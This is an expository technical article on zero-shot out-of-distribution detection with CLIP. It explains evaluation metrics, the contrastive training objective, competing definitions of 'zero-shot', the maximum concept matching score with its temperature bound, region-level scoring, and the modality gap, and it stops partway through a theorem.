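# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with vision-language models, and why it is insensitive to source-data shift

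## Out-of-distribution detection and how CLIP compares images with text

Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection decides whether an image belongs to any class on a given list, without training on labelled images of those classes. The detector compares the image with the class names, written as text, using a model that has learned from web data which captions go with which images. The usual model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Because the detector doesn't use labelled example images, replacing or mislabelling them doesn't change its scores, as it can for an ordinary detector trained on them. The zero-shot detector does depend on the class names and on how closely the images it is given resemble the image-caption pairs in CLIP's training data.

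### The task

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. Unless the classifier can reject the image, it labels the selfie as a type of food.

The task therefore has two parts, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the field, describes. The system must first decide whether the image's true class is on the list and, if it is, name that class. Classes on the list are known, and their images are in-distribution (ID). All other classes are unknown, and their images are out-of-distribution (OOD).

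Nearly every detector decides whether an image belongs to a known class by comparing a score with a threshold. The score S(x) of an image x should be high if x belongs to a known class and low otherwise. The detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ γ, where γ is the threshold, and rejects it otherwise.

In the ordinary approach the score comes from a classifier trained on source data, meaning labelled images of the known classes. For each image the classifier produces one number per class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

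$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as the score. The score is not a literal degree of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, because the exponential turns modest differences between the z's into large differences between the probabilities. But a detector only needs to rank OOD images below known ones, and OOD images did tend to get lower top probabilities. This score, called the maximum softmax probability, is still a standard baseline.

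### What can change between training and use

A detector's target data are the images it is used on, and they can differ from the source data in more than one way. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) gives an example that separates these differences. The known classes are two groups of indoor scenes, shopping and workplace, from SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. The target data contain more shopping and workplace scenes, as well as mountains and hills.

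The mountains are an example of semantic shift, which a detector should catch because the images come from a class that is not on the list. In covariate shift, known classes appear in a different style, quality or setting, such as when the target shops are darker than the source shops or photographed with a worse camera. The detector should accept these images because they still show shops.

Background shift is the broadest of these terms. It covers any difference between the known-class images in the source data and those in the target data. (The word has nothing to do with the backdrop of a photograph.) Chaudhari and colleagues write the target data as a mixture,

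$$P_T = (1-\alpha)\,P_{T,\text{known}} + \alpha\,P_{T,\text{unknown}}$$

where α is the share of unknown-class images. Background shift is present whenever the joint distribution of images and labels in the source, P_S(x, y), differs from P_{T,known}(x, y). Darker shops would count. So would a target with three workplaces to every shop where the source had equal numbers, or a "workplace" class made up mostly of offices in the source and mostly of factories in the target. The mountains do not enter into it, because they belong to the other term of the mixture. For a method that must learn from these two datasets, background shift is a serious matter: Chaudhari and colleagues point out that with no assumption linking the source to the known part of the target, nothing better than chance can be guaranteed.

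Source-data shift is a change in the source data while the class names and the target data stay fixed. For example, someone might replace the labelled photographs of shops and offices with photographs from another country, or with a set that has many wrong labels, and then run the detector on the same target images.

Researchers have not always agreed that covariate-shifted images count as known. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) objected that earlier tests either left such images out or treated them as OOD. One of their benchmarks uses chest X-rays from a Spanish regional image bank, labelled for COVID-19, as source data. It also includes X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a medical school in Hannover, which come from different machines. A diagnostic system that rejected the Hannover X-rays for that reason would be of little use outside the region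 that supplied its training images.

The same benchmark illustrates the difference between near and far OOD images. Bone X-rays and CT scans are near OOD because they look like medical images but belong to no known class. Handwritten digits and photographs of everyday objects are far OOD. For the indoor-scene task, a classroom would be near OOD and a mountain would be much further away.

The boundary between near and far OOD varies between papers. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) defines near-OOD images as differing from the known classes only in meaning, and far-OOD images as also differing visibly in appearance. Zhang and colleagues sort datasets by content when there are few known classes. For ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 varied object classes, they found this too ambiguous and instead sorted datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. They classed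 iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far OOD for ImageNet, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as near. A claim that a method is good at near OOD therefore means little unless we know which datasets were counted as near.

### Two measures of a detector

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten images, five from known classes and five OOD:

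- Known: 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.64
- OOD: 0.94, 0.70, 0.61, 0.57, 0.53

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image. Five images of each kind make 25 pairs. The known images at 0.99 and 0.97 each rank above all five OOD images, those at 0.92 and 0.85 each rank above four, and the one at 0.64 ranks above three. The known image scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

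FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. With only five known images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold falls to 0.64. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 0.94 and 0.70, are then also accepted, giving an FPR95 of 40%.

A few badly scored known images affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. Raising the 0.64 score to 0.75 increases AUROC from 84% to 88% but halves FPR95 from 40% to 20%. Both measures use only the order of the scores, so squaring all ten would change neither.

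Papers also differ over which group they call positive, which can change FPR95 but not AUROC. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the toy list this is 60% rather than 40%, because catching the OOD image that scores 0.94 also means rejecting three known images.

The softmax baseline performs fairly well by these measures. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) as known and scene photographs as OOD, and got an AUROC of 95%, even though the top probability for the scenes averaged 72%. With handwritten digits as known and printed letters as OOD, AUROC was 85%.

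### How CLIP learns to match images and text

CLIP replaces the trained classifier with a comparison between an image and a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. The similarity between an image embedding v and a text embedding t is the cosine of the angle between them:

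$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, its developers searched with 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody labelled the images with classes, so the captions were the only supervision.

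The CLIP team first tried training a model to write the caption of each image, but it learned slowly because an image can have many different captions. Training it to predict only which caption belongs to which image was far more efficient. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Of these N² pairings, N are real and the rest are mismatches. CLIP used a batch size of 32,768, which gives just over a billion pairings per batch. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches, which is why the objective is called contrastive.

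Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the objective out in full. With embeddings scaled to length one, so that v·t is simply the cosine, and with τ for the temperature, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

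The first fraction is a softmax over captions, which gives the probability that image i is matched to its own caption out of the N in the batch. The second is a softmax over images, which gives the probability that caption i is matched to its own image. The loss is zero only if both probabilities are one for every pair. Zhai and colleagues prefer a version of the loss that classifies each image-caption pairing separately as a match or not, and their SigLIP models use it. But CLIP remains the reference model for OOD detection. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) still uses CLIP-B/16 by default, a mid-sized version whose image encoder splits the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

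The temperature τ is needed because CLIP's cosines occupy a narrow band. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*, never saw a negative one, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4. A softmax over numbers that close together is almost flat, so dividing them by a small τ spreads them out. CLIP learned its temperature along with its other parameters, starting at 0.07. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give the final multiplier as 100 for all the CLIP models they used, which is a temperature of 0.01.

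### From matching captions to naming classes

A model that can pick the right caption can also classify, if the captions are class names. Radford and colleagues put each name into a template such as "a photo of a shop" and run the result through the text encoder. This happens once per list, and the embeddings can then be stored. For each new image, the image encoder produces v, and the probability of class k is

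$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\tau}}$$

CLIP predicts the class name with the highest probability. This is an ordinary softmax classifier, except that the weights for each class come from a sentence instead of being fitted to labelled images. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly this way. That matches the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

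The template matters because captions on the web are seldom a single word, and a bare word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the construction machine called a crane and another for the bird. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Even with these templates, CLIP stayed weak on satellite images, an instance of what Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call zero-shot shift.

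### Why CLIP needs a detector

The softmax probabilities for the listed names always sum to one, whatever the image shows. For example, if the names are "shop" and "workplace" and a supermarket photograph has cosines of 0.27 and 0.22 with them, "shop" gets 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01. These cosines are invented, but they lie in the range that Hessel and colleagues observed. A photograph of a mountain might have cosines of 0.13 and 0.16. Neither name fits, and both similarities are well below the supermarket's best, yet "workplace" gets 95.3% because the softmax depends only on the difference between the cosines, not on their overall level. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a tree that CLIP labels a bird. Its remedy, maximum concept matching (MCM), turns CLIP's match to the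 class names into a detection score.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran CLIP twice on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With all 1,000 class names, CLIP classified 31,023 images correctly. For the second run, they removed each image's own class name from the list, so all 50,000 answers were wrong. The top softmax probability partly separated these wrong answers from the first run's right answers, with an AUROC of 79.7%. But at a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were right, so roughly 34,000 of the 50,000 errors were accepted.

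This test is hard because ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as dog breeds, so deleting the true name often leaves a plausible neighbour. The 46.2% also depends on the artificial ratio of 50,000 wrong answers to 31,023 right ones. The AUROC does not depend on this ratio, and it is far below the 95% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for CIFAR-10 against scenes, a much easier pairing.

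CLIP's training pairs surely included a great many mountains, so unfamiliarity does not explain these errors. The mountain is OOD because "mountain" is not on the user's list of class names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD image for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever the pretraining data contained. If the user adds "mountain" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution, although its embedding has not changed.

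## What makes a detector zero-shot

Researchers agree that a zero-shot method uses no labelled examples of the classes, whereas a few-shot method uses a few of each. They disagree on what else a zero-shot detector may use, and on what "out-of-distribution" means for a model already trained on much of the web.

### No images of the known classes

In their survey, Miyai and colleagues call a detector zero-shot if it uses no in-distribution (ID) images in either training or inference. For inference, this must mean reference images, such as five photographs of shops that the detector compares with each new photograph, because many of the images being judged do show known classes. A method that keeps such a reference set is few-shot even if it trains nothing.

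The rule still allows a method to process the class names in any way and to train on other data. CLIPN, for example, adds a text encoder for negated descriptions to CLIP and trains it on CC-3M, a large set of captioned web images. The survey counts CLIPN as zero-shot because, after that one round of training, it works on many different tasks without further training images. CC-3M surely contains some images of dogs and shops, as does CLIP's own pretraining data, so the rule only makes sense if it bans images supplied as examples of the task's classes, rather than every image that happens to show one.

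LAPT is harder to classify. Given only the class names, it retrieves or generates images of the known classes and trains on them. Users don't have to collect or label anything, so it is as convenient as a zero-shot method. Miyai and colleagues nevertheless class it as few-shot, which seems right for questions about source data, because a different batch of retrieved images would produce a different detector.

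They would, however, accept a detector that learns from labelled images of some classes and then works on a list of entirely different ones, provided the two sets of classes differ clearly in meaning. For ImageNet, they suggest using the dataset's class hierarchy to keep similar classes on the same side of the split.

Other papers define zero-shot differently. *NegRefine* (2025) gives the detector only CLIP and the known class names, with no training data for fine-tuning CLIP or adjusting its prompt. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, allow no training "except using the given known class names". But their method, ZOC, trains a text generator on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, so they too must mean no training on examples of the task's classes.

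*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes its setting as zero-shot because the model operates only at test time, without training samples or true labels from the target domain. This definition allows a detector to update itself on the unlabelled images it receives during use. It is unclear whether the survey's rule also allows this, because some of those images show known classes and the detector learns from them, although no labels identify which ones they are.

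The table sorts the main cases. Every detector in it has CLIP and the known class names.

| What else the detector uses | Images of known classes | Names for unknown classes | Zero-shot if the test is "no ID images"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MCM) | None | None | Yes |
| The true names of the unknown classes | None | Correct ones | Yes |
| A text generator trained on other captions (ZOC) | None as examples of the task's classes | Guesses for each image | Yes |
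| Unlabelled test images, for updates during use | Some, unlabelled and mixed with OOD images | Depends on the method | Unclear |
| A few labelled images per known class | Yes | Depends on the method | No, few-shot |

All of these definitions concern the score. Choosing a threshold is a separate step, and it can use known-class images even when the score does not. Ming and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that a high share of ID images, such as 95%, are classified as ID.

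### What the detector knows about the unknown classes

The detector in the second row of the table passes the test, even though it is given the names of the OOD classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested such a detector in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the known data and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They gave CLIP the class names from both datasets but no training images from either. It reached an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method. They estimated their own AUROC at 96% when they tried to tell the two datasets apart by eye.

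Some of that gain must come from CLIP's much larger pretraining, but the ten extra names are information that a deployed system seldom has. Esmaeilpour and colleagues call it impractical to assume that these names are available, so they describe ZOC as the first zero-shot OOD detector. Miyai and colleagues agree that supplying the true names is infeasible in practice, but their definition of zero-shot concerns only images, so they still date zero-shot OOD detection from Fort and colleagues.

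Li and colleagues object to this way of sorting methods. Dividing them into few-shot and zero-shot, they argue, is a habit left over from detectors that worked on images alone. With CLIP, a class can be "unknown" in the sense that the detector has no pictures of it while its name sits in the prompt. They propose asking two questions about the OOD side instead: does the method use OOD images, and does it use OOD text? "OOD images" here means stand-ins, such as crops or blends of known-class images, and not the images in the test. The answers give four groups:

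- **Neither images nor text:** MCM, which uses only the known names.
- **Text only:** the method of Fort and colleagues, ZOC and CLIPN.
- **Images only:** LoCoOp, which treats the background regions of known-class images as outliers.
- **Both:** LAPT, which adds names from outside the list and blends images to make outliers.

The objection holds for comparisons of scoring rules. If one detector knows the names of the unknown classes and another doesn't, their AUROCs are weak evidence of which has the better scoring rule, even if both are zero-shot. But the four groups don't separate detectors that train on labelled images from those that don't. GalLoP trains its prompts on labelled images of the known classes, yet it is in the same group as MCM because neither uses any information about the unknown classes. Changing those images can change GalLoP but not MCM, which uses no labelled images.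 The older division into zero-shot and few-shot is therefore more useful for studying the effect of source data.

OOD detection also restricts the text prompts. Miyai and colleagues write that prompts written by hand for the OOD classes are "forbidden", even where they raise benchmark scores. An OOD image may show anything outside the list of known classes, so prompts that suit the four or five datasets in a benchmark may not help with other images. They contrast this with industrial inspection for product defects, where prompts describing a damaged object are standard practice because the images are expected to show only the product.

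### "In-distribution" without training images

The term "in-distribution" comes from detectors with a training set, which a zero-shot detector lacks. The survey instead defines the term by the user's list of class names. Ming and colleagues had made the same choice in 2022, and they explicitly ruled out defining it by the pretraining data.

Suppose the class names are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image shows a boat, an example Esmaeilpour and colleagues use to illustrate ZOC. Under the name-based definition, the detector should reject the image because "boat" is not on the list. CLIP's pretraining data must have included thousands of boats, so if "in-distribution" meant "like the pretraining data", the detector should accept the image. CLIP would then have to give it one of six wrong labels, which is what the detector is meant to prevent.

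Conversely, a class can be in-distribution even if CLIP has never seen it. Suppose the user adds to the list of class names a car model that went on sale after CLIP's pretraining ended. Photographs of the car are now in-distribution because its name is on the list, so the detector makes a mistake if it rejects them.

Miller and colleagues make the same change for open-set recognition, the closely related task of recognising listed classes while rejecting all others. The limit used to be a finite training set, and for models like CLIP it is a finite list of names. Their test of deleting each image's true class from the list, described earlier for CLIP, covered six models. With the full list, these models named between 62% and 79% of the ImageNet images correctly, so they could recognise most of the classes. Yet with the best of the simple scores for each model, AUROC for separating right answers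 from the forced wrong ones was only about 80% to 85%. A model that can recognise a class when its name is listed may still fail to reject the alternatives when the name is missing. Listing every word in the dictionary would remove the problem in theory, but Miller and colleagues found that longer lists caused more misclassifications.

Defining the in-distribution classes by name can leave their boundaries unclear. A canoe is arguably in-distribution if the list contains "vehicle", but this is less clear if the list contains "ship". A training set would settle the question by including canoes or leaving them out. With only a name, the correct answer depends on what the user means by "ship", while the score depends on how captions on the web use the word. The detector doesn't flag a mismatch between the two, so the user would have to find it by checking some images by hand.

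### Can a class seen in pretraining count as novel?

Chaudhari and colleagues raise a different worry about methods built on CLIP and similar models. The pretraining data are private, so nobody can confirm that a class is absent from them. That makes it infeasible, they argue, to assemble classes that are truly novel, or to evaluate such methods fairly. Their own main experiment on scene photographs shows the standard they have in mind. It starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they picked SUN397 as the test data because its categories are completely different from ImageNet's. Anyone can check that by reading two public lists. For CLIP there is no list to read. (They did not treat the problem as a reason to leave CLIP out: they tested ZOC anyway, and also ran their own method on a CLIP image encoder.)

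Defining novelty by name partly resolves this. If "novel" means "not on the list", then mountains are novel for a list of shops and workplaces, and a test with mountains measures what it is supposed to measure. A detector can legitimately use knowledge of what mountains look like to tell that a photograph doesn't show a shop, just as a human sorter could.

OOD images that resemble the pretraining data are also a realistic threat. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) call them PT-OOD in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* and point out that detecting samples unfamiliar to a network is no longer always the right goal. Pretraining sets now contain vast numbers of web images, and a malicious user could submit similar images to an online classifier. A benchmark that excluded everything CLIP had seen would leave out PT-OOD images.

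But the reply does not fully answer the objection, because some users want to detect things that are new to everyone. Chaudhari and colleagues, for example, mention sorting pathology slides into known and novel types of tumour. A novel tumour is missing from the hospital's list and may well be missing from CLIP's pretraining data too, so a detector's success at rejecting mountains is weak evidence that it would reject the tumour. Such a test supports the claim that the detector can reject familiar things the user did not list, which is narrower than the claim that it detects novel classes.

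Li and colleagues make a similar point about what they call "OOD information leakage", which they expect to distort results in either direction. Features learned in pretraining may lead the model to place an OOD image in a known class, which lowers the score. Or a method with "no" or "not" in its prompts may recognise the OOD class, which inflates the score. They recommend testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs, which should overlap less with the pretraining data. But this would make the known classes less familiar as well as the unknown ones, so a poor result might only mean that CLIP does not understand the list of known classes.

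It is harder to make comparisons between methods fair just by defining "zero-shot" carefully. When a CLIP-based detector beats a network trained on ImageNet and the source images, the detector has had the benefit of CLIP's pretraining data, which may include the test photographs. The result may still help a user choose a system, but it can't show that comparing images with names detects OOD images better than learning from examples does.

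A cleaner experiment is possible in principle. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest building a benchmark around public pretraining data such as LAION, a collection of web images with captions, though they expect this to take significant effort. OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to CLIP, already has versions pretrained on LAION's two-billion-pair set. Researchers could search the captions for each class name and keep only the classes that never appear. The search would still miss some objects that are pictured but not named, such as a boat in a photograph captioned "our day at the beach".

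## Scoring an image by its match to the known class names

Ming and colleagues introduced maximum concept matching (MCM) in 2022. It needs only CLIP and the list of known class names, and it accepts an image as in-distribution if one name matches the image clearly better than the others do. Most later zero-shot detectors extend MCM or use it as a baseline.

### The score and the decision rule

As in CLIP classification, the detector compares an image x with each of the K class names, written as a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog". With s_k(x) for the cosine between the image embedding v and the name embedding t_k, the MCM score is the largest softmax probability:

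$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{k}\frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

If the score is at least the threshold γ, the detector accepts the image and labels it with the class name that has the highest cosine similarity. Ming and colleagues usually set the temperature τ to 1 instead of CLIP's 0.01.

Suppose the class names are dog, cat and car, and the detector receives a photo of a dog and a photo of a boat. The cosines in this example are invented.

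| Photo | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "car" | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
| Boat | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.336 | 0.58 |

The two photos' highest cosines barely differ, so a threshold on the cosine itself would have to fall between 0.27 and 0.28 to separate them. But the dog photo matches one name well and the other two poorly, while the boat photo matches all three about equally. The softmax score reflects this difference because it depends on how much higher the best match is than the rest.

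At temperature 1 the two scores look too close to be useful, but a detector only needs to rank the dog above the boat. They are close because no score can fall below 1/K, here 0.333, and a softmax over such similar numbers stays just above that floor. When τ is large compared with the differences between the cosines, the score is approximately

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

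where s_max is the highest cosine and s̄ the average over all names. So at temperature 1, MCM ranks images almost entirely by how far the best match stands above the average match. That distance is 0.06 for the dog and 0.007 for the boat.

At temperature 0.01, only names that match the image almost as well as the best one have much effect on the score, which causes trouble when two names on the list mean nearly the same thing. Suppose the user adds "puppy", with a cosine of 0.28 for the dog photo and 0.26 for the boat photo. The dog photo's score drops from 0.9996 to 0.50, barely above the boat photo's 0.48, because "dog" and "puppy" split the probability between them. At temperature 1, the dog photo's best match is still 0.045 above its average, while the boat photo's is only 0.0075 above. ImageNet has many such near-duplicates, including among its dog breeds.

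### Why the softmax helps

For an ordinary classifier, the softmax often makes detection worse. Training has already pushed the true class's output well above the others, and the exponential exaggerates any lead that one class happens to have on an OOD image. CLIP, by contrast, is trained by comparing images with whole captions, and its cosines between an image and a list of class names end up close together. Ming and colleagues observed that OOD images in particular have similar cosines with all the known names. They attribute this partly to the high dimension of the embeddings (512 for CLIP-B/16), since points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere tend to be about equally far apart.

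They turn this observation into a uniformity assumption. Let s₍₁₎ be an OOD image's highest cosine, s₍₂₎ its second highest, and δ some positive number. The assumption is that every OOD image satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq(1)}\left[s_{(2)}-s_i\right] < \delta$$

The assumption is that, once we leave out the best-matching class name, the highest remaining cosine is less than δ above the average of the remaining cosines. For the boat photo, the remaining cosines are both 0.26, so the left side of the inequality is zero. The assumption does not limit the cosine of the best-matching name.

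Their theorem compares MCM with a detector that uses the highest cosine directly and accepts an image if it exceeds a threshold γ₀. MCM accepts no larger a share of OOD images than this detector if its temperature exceeds

$$T = \frac{\gamma\,(K-1)\,(\gamma_0+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\gamma-1}$$

The formula requires Kγ > 1. This condition is mild because every score is at least 1/K, so a threshold γ at or below 1/K would accept every image.

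The proof is short. An image passes MCM only if the sum of e^((sᵢ − s₍₁₎)/τ) over all names is at most 1/γ. Since eˣ is never less than 1 + x, the best cosine must then exceed the others by a total of at least (K − 1/γ)τ. The uniformity assumption limits how much of that total can come from the gap between the second-best name and the rest, so most of it must come from the lead of the best name over the second. This gives

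$$s_{(1)} > s_{(2)} - \delta + \frac{(K-1/\gamma)\,\tau}{K-1}$$

If τ exceeds T, the right side is larger than γ₀. Any OOD image that passes the MCM threshold would therefore also pass the cosine threshold.

Ming and colleagues checked the bound with 100 ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist as OOD. Reading values off their score distributions, they estimated γ₀ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, s₍₂₎ ≈ 0.23 and γ ≈ 0.011. With K = 100,

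$$T \approx \frac{0.011\times 99\times(0.26+0.03-0.23)}{100\times 0.011-1} = \frac{0.0653}{0.1} \approx 0.65$$

A temperature of 1 is above this. In the experiment, the softmax at temperature 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points, and a temperature of 10 did about as well.

The experiment is better evidence than the calculation, which is very sensitive to rounding. The denominator is 1.1 − 1, so if γ were 0.0105 instead of 0.011, T would be about 1.25 and a temperature of 1 would no longer qualify. The calculation also uses one typical value for the second-highest cosine, which varies from image to image. For an image where this cosine is 0.19, T is about 1.09.

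A high temperature is not enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. Raising τ pushes all the scores towards 1/K, so the threshold γ must also fall, which raises T. At high temperatures, the condition is roughly that a known image at the threshold must have a best cosine at least γ₀ + δ − s₍₂₎, or 0.06, above its average cosine. Whether known images have this margin depends on CLIP and the class names, not on the temperature.

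### Results on ImageNet and smaller lists

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, MCM with CLIP-B/16 had an average FPR95 of 42.74% and an AUROC of 90.77%. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, two collections of scenes (SUN and Places) and a collection of textures. Using the highest cosine without the softmax gave 69.08% and 83.59%. The benefit was much smaller for some other lists:

| Known classes | FPR95 with softmax (%) | FPR95 without softmax (%) |
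|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars (car models) | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 1.70 | 0.14 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60 | 13.93 |
| ImageNet-1K | 42.74 | 69.08 |

For pets, the softmax made detection slightly worse, probably because it discards the overall level of the cosines. A photo of a cat matches every cat breed fairly well, so its best match doesn't stand far above the average, while a photo of a forest matches no breed well. The overall level therefore helps to tell the two apart. With 1,000 varied names, almost any image matches something moderately well, so the level is less useful and the best match's lead over the other names is more useful.

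Textures were the hardest of the four OOD sets for ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 57.77% against 30.91% for iNaturalist. A larger model, CLIP-L/14, lowered the average FPR95 to 38.17% but did slightly worse on textures. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) projected CLIP's image embeddings onto two dimensions and found that the textures clustered close to the ImageNet photographs. They also found that detectors of this kind tolerate ordinary image noise well but are highly sensitive to prompt wording. Ming and colleagues lowered the larger model's average FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23% just by averaging the embeddings of five prompt templates, including "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many".

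These were strong results in 2022 for a method with no training. MCM is now mainly a baseline, and it does much worse on harder tests. On the OpenOOD benchmark with ImageNet as the known data, *Respecting Modality Gap* (2026) reports an AUROC for MCM of 84.8% on far OOD and 60.1% on near OOD, which is not far above chance.

### Matching parts of an image

MCM compares each class name with a single embedding of the whole image. CLIP-B/16 combines information from a 14-by-14 grid of regions into this embedding without using the class names. If a cradle takes up a small part of a photograph, the rest of the scene can dominate the embedding, and MCM may reject the image even though "cradle" is a known class.

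Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score for the best-matching region. They take the information from each region before CLIP combines it and project it into the space that images and text share. This gives 196 local embeddings v₁ to v₁₉₆. The local score is the highest softmax probability for any name in any region, and the final score adds it to MCM with a weight λ:

$$S_{\text{local}}(x) = \max_{i,k}\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}, \qquad S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{local}}(x)$$

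On ImageNet, with λ = 0.5, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.74% to 35.25% and raised AUROC from 90.77% to 91.51%. The local score performs poorly by itself, with an FPR95 of 73.59% and an AUROC of 73.73%, because an OOD image can pass as known if just one of its 196 regions resembles a known class. The local score can also miss a known object that fills the picture, because no single region shows much of it. In one example, the local score wrongly rejects a large jacamar (a tropical bird) and MCM wrongly rejects a cradle, but the combined score accepts both.

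Temperature matters for the local score too. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 reduced AUROC on ImageNet from 91.51% to 84.70%, which is consistent with the problem of near-duplicate names. Textures were again an exception to the general improvement, because although FPR95 fell a little, AUROC also fell, from 86.11% to 85.54%. AUROC on textures rose with a different image encoder, ResNet-50, so looking at regions does not always lower it.

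The user also has to choose λ. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the image, and 1 for scenes with several objects. A higher λ makes the detector more likely to accept a picture in which a known object appears among unknown ones. Whether this is desirable depends on the application.

### Can a name stand in for images of its class?

MCM uses the embedding of "a photo of a dog" as a prototype, a single point that represents dogs. Prototypes can also be built from photographs. Ming and colleagues tried this on ImageNet by averaging the image embeddings of each class. They scored each new image by its distance to the nearest average, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the embeddings vary in each direction. This gave an AUROC of 73.14%, compared with 90.77% for MCM with the same image encoder. But the test changed both the prototypes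 and the distance measure, so it doesn't show that names make better prototypes than photographs do.

CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings form separate clusters, which researchers call the modality gap. *Respecting Modality Gap* argues that because of this gap, class names are generally the wrong prototypes, and that no rewording of the prompt can fix this.

The argument starts from an idealised case with labelled images. Suppose we could use them to learn the best unit-length prototype w_y for each class y, meaning the set of prototypes that minimises the usual classification loss. The first theorem gives the form of the solution:

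$$w_y^* \;\propto \sum_{i:\,y_i=y}(1-\pi_{iy})\,v_i \;-\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq y}\pi_{iy}\,v_i$$

Here π_iy is the probability that the resulting classifier assigns to class y for image i. The prototype moves towards images of its own class and away from images of other classes, and images that the classifier predicts poorly get the most weight. Because the formula only adds and subtracts multiples of image embeddings, the best prototype must lie in their span S, the set of all such combinations.

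A name's embedding t_y need not lie in S. The second theorem bounds its distance from the best prototype:

$$\lVert t_y-w_y^*\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_S(t_y)\rVert\right)$$

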